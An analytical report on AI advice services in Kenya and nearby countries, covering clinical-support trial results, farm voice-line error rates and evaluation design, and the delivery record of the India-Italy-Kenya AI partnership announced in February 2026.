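Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI assistant called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during visits. A green light means no concern, yellow offers advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had chosen at random which clinicians got it.

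A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. The benefit grew after Penda began coaching clinicians who ignored red warnings. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and helped analyse it.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better than the others. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

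A later randomised trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, directly measured the health of more than 9,600 patients at 16 Penda clinics. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, which is not a significant difference. Independent clinicians again rated the AI group's treatment plans as better.

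NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, also not significant. The two accounts disagree on whether failures rose or fell, perhaps because one figure is adjusted for differences between the groups. Either way, the trial did not show that AI helped patients recover. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. The tool costs 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify it.

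These results apply well to a tool for Kenyan health workers, but poorly to a phone line that advises sick people directly. Penda's clinicians could examine the patient and reject a bad suggestion. A caller who describes her child's fever in Luganda has no clinician to do this, and the software may also get her words wrong. Offering the service to community health workers first would be safer.

### People the service leaves out

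In Kenya, 50% of men and 42% of women have access to a smartphone, according to industry figures that 60 Decibels cites. The gap is much wider among the Farmer.Chat users surveyed, only 28% of whom were women.

The women who used the app were more satisfied than the men and more likely to say it met all their needs. Of these women, 42% had discovered it through training, compared with 15% of the men. This suggests that reaching women is harder than persuading them of the app's value, and that in-person training helps. An ordinary phone line would remove the need for a smartphone, but a woman who shares her husband's phone may still miss a call about planting.

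Interviewing only users would miss the people the service doesn't reach. Researchers should start from a list of households in each village and include those without a phone. If many of the people without phones are poor or elderly, the operator could pay field officers or village group leaders to call on their behalf.

Some people can reach the service but not follow its answers. Collis and colleagues describe a survey in which a third of farmers did not find the information easy to understand, and the problem was more common among those with less schooling. The true share is probably higher, because 30% of the people surveyed had been to university or a similar institution.

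Callers may also stop using a service that recognizes their dialect poorly. Suppose a service understands 90% of callers from Nairobi but only 60% from the coast. If a tenth of its callers live on the coast, its average is still 87%. If those coastal callers give up, the average will rise even though the service has not improved.

### Wrong doses and who answers for them

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with expert-checked advice for farmers in Bihar. On 200 pesticide questions, Digital Green's improved system contradicted the experts about three times, and ordinary models about six times. These numbers are too small to show a reliable difference. No version made more than two errors of over double the recommended dose, but even one in 200 would mean 50 in every 10,000 pesticide questions.

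Missing information was far more common. GPT-4o Mini included 26% of the facts that experts wanted, and 50% after training on expert advice. Today's large models probably do better. But a service that runs on a phone has to use a small model. The smallest one tested, with eight billion parameters, improved only from 13% to 15%. Swahili-Gemma has one billion, which is another reason to limit it to approved text.

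If a farmer loses her crop after a bad answer, she may not know whether the speech recogniser transcribed her words wrongly, the language model changed a number or an agronomist approved an outdated dose. At Penda, clinicians kept responsibility for every decision, but a farm line usually has nobody on the call with that responsibility. The operator should therefore take responsibility to the farmer first and settle with its suppliers afterwards. It should let her complain in her own language and have insurance or a fund to pay for losses.

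### Auditing and the cost of delay

Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation argued at the Delhi summit that health AI must be auditable, meaning that people can trace how it reached its advice, as they can with a doctor's. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, he said, a colleague can find out whether she failed to ask the right question or wrote down the answer incorrectly.

In the same answer, recorded by Digital Watch, Mundel also said that hundreds of thousands of young children die for every year that the next generation of malaria vaccines is late. On this view, an overly cautious regulator can also cause deaths. The foundation's September report adds that there is only a short time to influence who benefits from AI, according to allAfrica.

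The need is urgent, but delay harms people only to the extent that the services would have helped them. Nobody yet knows how much a health line would help, and the Penda trial is a reason not to assume the benefit is large. The case for moving quickly is stronger for farm advice, where a trial has found larger harvests and many mistakes are less dangerous.

Auditing need not take long either. If callers agree, an operator can save the recording, the transcript, the approved text and the final answer from the first day. These records would show whether the service misheard the caller or used the wrong source, which covers much of what Mundel asks for. Explaining how a model's internal calculations produced an answer is still a research problem. A trial can also fit into a normal launch. An operator that can't reach every village in its first season can draw lots to decide which ones go first,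 then compare those villages with the ones still waiting.

### A test for one service

Suppose an operator plans a Swahili line for bean farmers in Embu, starting with the long rains in March. A workable test would have these parts:

1. Baseline. In January, interviewers visit 1,000 households in 100 villages. They record the last harvest, planting dates, schooling, languages, and who in the household controls a phone.
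2. Comparison group. Researchers draw lots, and 50 villages get the line in March while the others wait a year. They assign whole villages because farmers talk, and 79% of the Farmer.Chat users surveyed had shared its advice in the previous month.
3. A trial run. For the first few weeks, the software drafts answers that callers do not hear, while agronomists give the real ones. Penda used a similar "shadow mode" to see which warnings its other clinicians would have received.
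4. Expert checks. Each month, Kenyan agronomists review 300 randomly chosen calls, from the recording to the spoken answer. Two of them separately rate a quarter of the calls, to check that they agree. The operator publishes the results by sex, region and topic.
5. Error reporting. Callers can press a key to reach a person or report bad advice. An agronomist calls back within a day, and the operator publishes a monthly list of errors and corrections.
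6. Results. Interviewers visit the fields to check planting dates and return after the harvest. They repeat this in the short rains, because the effects of advice can fade.

This test is large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of farmers who plant at the recommended time. It is too small to detect a rise of 2 percentage points, like that from text messages, which would take about 24,000 farmers. Reliably detecting a 4% gain in harvest would take about 10,000 farmers. The operator could therefore first test whether farmers act on the advice, and pay for the larger harvest trial only if they do.

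With more money, researchers could add a third group that gets simple recorded messages. If the recordings worked as well as the AI line, the ministry could save most of the cost. Paulin Basinga, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, said in November that "It is not every time you need to deploy AI" (Capital FM, *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI*, 2026).

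The operator should also agree in advance when to stop. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| What happens | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| One answer recommends a banned pesticide or more than double the safe dose | Stops all pesticide answers that day and phones everyone who may have heard similar advice |
| More than 5% of the answers checked on one topic could damage a crop | Stops that topic until 300 new test answers meet the standard |
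| The service understands one group of callers much less often than the rest | Connects that group to staff and collects more recordings, with consent |
| The weather forecast is more than two days old | Stops advising on when to plant or spray |

Someone outside the operator, such as the county's agriculture officer, should also have the power to order a pause, because an operator with a launch target has a reason to treat a serious error as a one-off.

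### A worked example: 100,000 registrations

The figures below are for an imaginary Kenyan phone line over one year. Most are assumptions that an operator would replace with its own measurements.

| Step | Share who continue | Farmers left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | – | 100,000 | Starting point |
| Asked a question | 60% | 60,000 | Assumption |
| The service understood it | 80% | 48,000 | Assumption |
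| Heard correct, clear advice | 85% | 40,800 | Assumption |
| Followed the advice | 50% | 20,400 | Close to the 49% in the 60 Decibels survey |
| Gained as a result | 50% | 10,200 | Assumption: the others would have done the same anyway, or lost the gain to bad weather |

About one in ten registered farmers gains. If each of those farmers has a bean crop worth $250 and harvests 10% more, each gains $25, and together they gain $255,000.

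Some farmers also lose money. In this example, the service understands 7,200 callers but gives them wrong or unclear advice. If half of them act on it and one in ten of those loses $50, the losses total $18,000, leaving a net benefit of $237,000.

At the earlier estimate of three cents a minute, running the line would cost about $243,000, allowing for the 40,000 people who never call. So a service with 100,000 registrations could cost slightly more than farmers gain from it. If it understood 90% of questions instead of 80%, the net benefit would rise to about $267,000, enough to cover the cost.

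The estimate would be much higher using the result of the Odisha trial. If all 100,000 farmers harvested 4.12% more, the gain would be worth about $1.03 million, before any extra spending on labour or supplies. One reason for the difference is that Ama Krushi phoned farmers every week, and 94% of those invited used it in the first year, whereas farmers in the Kenyan example have to make the call themselves. Weekly calls would cost more, but they could reach many of the 40,000 farmers who registered and never asked a question.

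## Comparing delivery with the promises of February 2026

Outsiders cannot yet test any of the partnership's 15 use cases this way, because searches in English and Italian found no public list of them. The partners' clearest joint result is the voice system they demonstrated at GITEX Kenya in May. Most of the other activity officials mention alongside the letter was the AI Hub's own work.

### From the signing to December

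| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose work |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Signing in New Delhi | The three partners |
| March | Note on the 100 pathways | EkStep |
| 12 March | Matchmaking event in Turin | AI Hub |
| May | Modi and Meloni agree to seek projects with African partners | Indian and Italian governments |
| 19–20 May | Voice demonstration at GITEX Kenya | EkStep, the AI Hub and two African companies |
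| 29 May | Cyber4Africa opens for applications | AI Hub |
| 17 June | Seven partnerships in Bologna | AI Hub |
| September | Statement on Italian money for AI infrastructure | Kenya's foreign ministry |

Even the May demonstration was only partly a joint effort. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development describes no contribution to it by Kenya's ICT ministry, which signed the letter. Kenyan officials may have helped in ways the Hub left out, such as by introducing the companies.

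The Turin gathering was a business event where African companies pitched to Italian and European ones and held one-to-one meetings. More than 200 people attended. AI4I (2026), an Italian institute for industrial AI that took part, gives the same figure. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi mentioned "commitments" but listed no deals. It named nine African participants and described only one, Hasab AI, as working on audio in African languages. Urso said in a recorded message that he wanted to repeat the event in other Italian cities. The letter with India and Kenya was mentioned in one sentence.

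Cyber4Africa helps AI start-ups find and fix security weaknesses. According to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Cyber4Africa Launched* (2026), the Hub works on it with Cyber 4.0, an Italian cybersecurity centre, and the Kenyan arm of the American company Cisco. The start-ups get six months of security assessments, training and technical support. Applications closed on 8 June, so the first group could not have finished before December. The organisers announced the programme at the Nairobi forum, before the letter existed, and the embassy names no Indian partner.

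### The seven Bologna partnerships

The companies signed at a technology park in Bologna after two days of meetings. UNDP describes these agreements:

| Parties | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| DeepLeaf and Fondazione Edmund Mach, an Italian farm research institute | Scientific checks of DeepLeaf's crop disease models, and an exchange of knowledge |
| IRIS Africa and the Africa Compute Fund | Wider access to AI infrastructure |
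| IRIS Africa and Chestify AI Labs | Help to deploy and expand AI for health care |
| IRIS Africa and Crane AI Labs | Work on local languages and voice technology |
| Twist and Crane AI Labs | Refurbished phones, tablets and laptops for offline voice AI |
| Twist and the Africa Compute Fund | The same devices, linked to computing |
| Apodissi/Afrigene and Armstrong EdTech | AI for education, including multilingual learning and science teaching |

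The total is seven only if Twist's two agreements count separately, and Twist has so far only "expressed interest" in supplying devices. UNDP gives no sum of money, deadline or target number of users for any of the seven.

The agreements with Crane could help the voice services, but no Indian organisation signed any of the seven. Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also treats the three-country partnership as a separate activity. DeepLeaf's agreement may be the most valuable to outsiders, because it brings in a research institute to check whether a company's models work. DeepLeaf, Chestify and the Africa Compute Fund had all been in Turin in March, so the matchmaking there may have helped.

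### What officials said later

In June, Italy's ambassador to India, Antonio Bartoli, told ANI (2026) that India and Italy could work together more in Africa on farming, water, health and education. He also mentioned the letter but did not name any use case that had started.

Kenya's foreign ministry, not its ICT ministry, issued the September statement on Italian money. As Capital FM reported it, the ministry described Kenya as having a leading role in the programme but did not mention India.

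On 13 October Nilekani told a Bloomberg forum in New Delhi that India would lead in delivering AI to people on a large scale. His remarks, reported in IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026), covered India's experience with large systems, the supply of chips and the prospects of companies like Infosys, which he co-founded. They fit EkStep's general aims but are not evidence of progress in Kenya.

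### Demonstrations, pilots and regular services

In a demonstration, the builders choose the questions, the speaker and the room. In a pilot, a limited group of real users ask their own questions, usually until a set end date. A service in regular use is open to everyone it is meant for, somebody has agreed to keep paying for it, and people come back after trying it once.

Announcements often don't make these differences clear. The AI Hub lists "a live deployment of VoicERA" among the things it showed at GITEX Kenya, which here means software running on a device at a trade fair. A reasonable way to check a phone line is to call it on an ordinary weekday three months after the launch and ask a question the builders did not supply.

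| Activity | Stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voice system at GITEX Kenya | Demonstration | Presenters used it on a stage |
| Hello Tractor and Shamba Records | Planned pilots | "Getting ready" in May, with no starting date |
| Equity Bank | Under discussion | No agreement announced |
| MsingiAI's voice agent, Nia, in western Kenya | Pilot | Farmers called from ordinary phones for a week |
| Crane's phone app, TANO | Early testing | Teachers, health workers and farmers tried it |
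| Chestify's X-ray software | Probably in regular use | Nearly 50,000 patients screened, according to UNDP |
| DeepLeaf's crop monitoring | Probably in regular use | About five million farmers, according to its founder |
| MahaVISTAAR in India | In regular use | Open to farmers across Maharashtra since 2025 |

The activities furthest along are the least connected to the letter. Chestify and DeepLeaf don't depend on the partnership's voice software, and MahaVISTAAR began before the letter and serves Indian farmers. The Nia trial is much closer to what the partners promised because it involved Kenyan farmers and one of the partnership's suppliers, but nobody has publicly identified it as one of the 15 use cases.

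Turin, Bologna and Cyber4Africa don't belong in the table because they support companies instead of answering the public's questions. They could still lead to services, and they should be judged by what the companies do afterwards.

### Five promises, one by one

| Promise | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three-country working group | Without public evidence | Italian Embassy in Nairobi, which announced it |
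| 15 first use cases | Without public evidence | Italian Embassy in Nairobi, which announced them |
| Shared voice models | Partly done | AI Hub for Sustainable Development |
| Five documents for later adopters | Without public evidence of a finished version | AI Hub for Sustainable Development |
| Published pathways | Partly done in India, without public evidence from this partnership | EkStep Foundation |

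Work described as "without public evidence" may still have happened, as the working group shows. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's list of Hub events and articles from 5 February to 24 September includes no meeting of the group, but officials could easily have met by video without announcing it. People in India, Italy, Kenya and Uganda also had to coordinate their contributions to the GITEX system, so some kind of joint team probably exists. The group is supposed to monitor the use cases, but no names, dates or findings from it are public.

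The missing information about the 15 use cases is harder to explain, because services for the public eventually have to be announced. The Hub did not mention the number 15 in its May release. It described two kinds of use, farm advice and financial services, and named three companies that might offer them. Even if each company counted as a separate use case, 12 would be unaccounted for. The Hub also gave no examples from health, education or public services, three of the five sectors in the letter.

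Some of the missing use cases may have started with little publicity. A Kenyan farm line, for example, might first advertise on Swahili radio or through a county office, which searches in English and Italian would miss. Opening services next year would not clearly break the promise, since only the IANS version sets an end date. Under that version, the partners had less than four weeks left.

MsingiAI and Crane have published shared voice models for Swahili and Luganda that other developers can download and build on, subject to licence limits on some of them. The partnership's contribution is clearest for Luganda, because Crane trained its speech synthesiser on Leonardo. Two languages are a reasonable start on what Kenya's Ministry of ICT called "multilingual voice models", but too few to fulfil the promise across Africa.

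The partners added the promise of five documents in May:

1. Templates for farm advice and financial services, which a ministry or company could adapt to its own languages and rules.
2. A guide to how Africans use voice services, covering phone channels, mixed languages and trust. It will have a section on what Africa can teach India.
3. Step-by-step instructions for training African language models on European supercomputers.
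4. An account of how to move those models to African computers, including how to host them and charge for their use.
5. Instructions for connecting African speech models to VoicERA.

All five were "under development" at the time, and the Hub gave no completion dates. UNDP and Italy's foreign ministry mentioned none of them in their June announcements, though both promoted a separate brief about the Hub's start-ups. The third and fifth should be the quickest to finish, since Crane has already trained on Leonardo and the GITEX team has connected Sauti to VoicERA. Good versions of the first two would need evidence from farmers and bank customers, so the lack of running pilots may be delaying them.

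The Hub called the GITEX demonstration the "most visible proof-point yet" of an AI diffusion pathway. The partnership has some of the toolkit that EkStep requires, namely code and models, but it has not published the guide or shown a deployment at scale. It therefore appears to have contributed none of the 100 pathways so far.

EkStep's March note gives no total for the wider campaign. It says that "several" pathways are already live and calls MahaVISTAAR the most fully documented. It presents the services in Ethiopia and at Amul as users of earlier pathways, and it is unclear whether either also counts as a new one. EkStep was still documenting other pathways for its shared repository, so any up-to-date count has to start there. If only MahaVISTAAR was complete in March, the campaign would need 99 more by the end of 2030, or between one and two a month.

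### What outside reporting adds

Most of this record comes from the partners, their embassies and companies in their programmes, all of which have reasons to make the work look successful. Their figures can also be hard to interpret. In March the Nairobi embassy reported that Hub start-ups were already working on AI in more than 40 African languages, but in the same release it gave the Hub's target for 2028 as AI systems in more than 30. The figures may measure different things, so a reader can't tell how much progress the target requires.

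Much of the press coverage repeats official statements. TechArena (2026), a Kenyan technology site, called the agreement one of the most structured of its kind involving an African government, but largely restated the announcement. NE Herald (2026) attributed its account to the Italian embassy. The 2026 deadline for 15 pilots also appears in New Kerala's *Italy-India-Kenya AI Pact to Drive Inclusive Innovation Across Africa* (2026), but that article reprints the IANS story, so it does not independently confirm the date.

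iAfrica reported in February that Italy expected to launch an accelerator for African start-ups, backed by a €50 million fund, within two or three months, which meant by late May. The embassy's list of Hub events shows no such launch by late September. Decode39's *Italy, India and Kenya launch AI alliance* warned at the outset that delivery at scale would depend on financing and execution. That warning looks well judged, since there is no public budget or list of services.

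The Taiwanese report on Nia is more informative about the technology than any coverage of the signing, because it describes Kenyan farmers using a voice agent on their own phones. A Kenyan newspaper could cover the planned pilots similarly by asking Hello Tractor and Shamba Records for the start dates and then visiting some of the farmers.

### Documents that would settle the open points

| Document | Who could publish it | What it would settle |
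|---|---|---|
| List of use cases, with each one's operator, country, language, stage and starting date | The working group | Whether all 15 exist, and how far each has got |
| Monthly user numbers, including how many people returned | The operators | Whether a pilot has become a service in regular use |
| Code and model releases, with licences and instructions | EkStep, MsingiAI and Crane | Whether another team could rebuild the GITEX system |
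| Budgets and contracts | The two ministries, EkStep and the companies | Who pays, and for how long |
| Evaluation reports, including failures | The operators and outside researchers | Whether the advice is correct and helps people |

The list of use cases should come first, because the other documents are hard to interpret without it. It could fit on one page without revealing any company's secrets. The code is the easiest item to check without the partners' help, because EkStep hosts VoicERA publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing software. A developer can look there for the connection to Sauti and try to run it.

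Outsiders can also ask for the official documents. Kenya's access to information law gives citizens the right to request documents from public bodies, which normally have 21 days to answer. Italy's law lets anyone make a request and sets a 30-day limit for answering. Both laws have exceptions that could cover foreign relations, so the ministries might refuse some requests. India's equivalent law applies mainly to public authorities, so it probably would not cover EkStep, a private foundation. A Kenyan journalist could start by asking the ICT ministry for the letter, the names of the working group's members and the current list of use cases.
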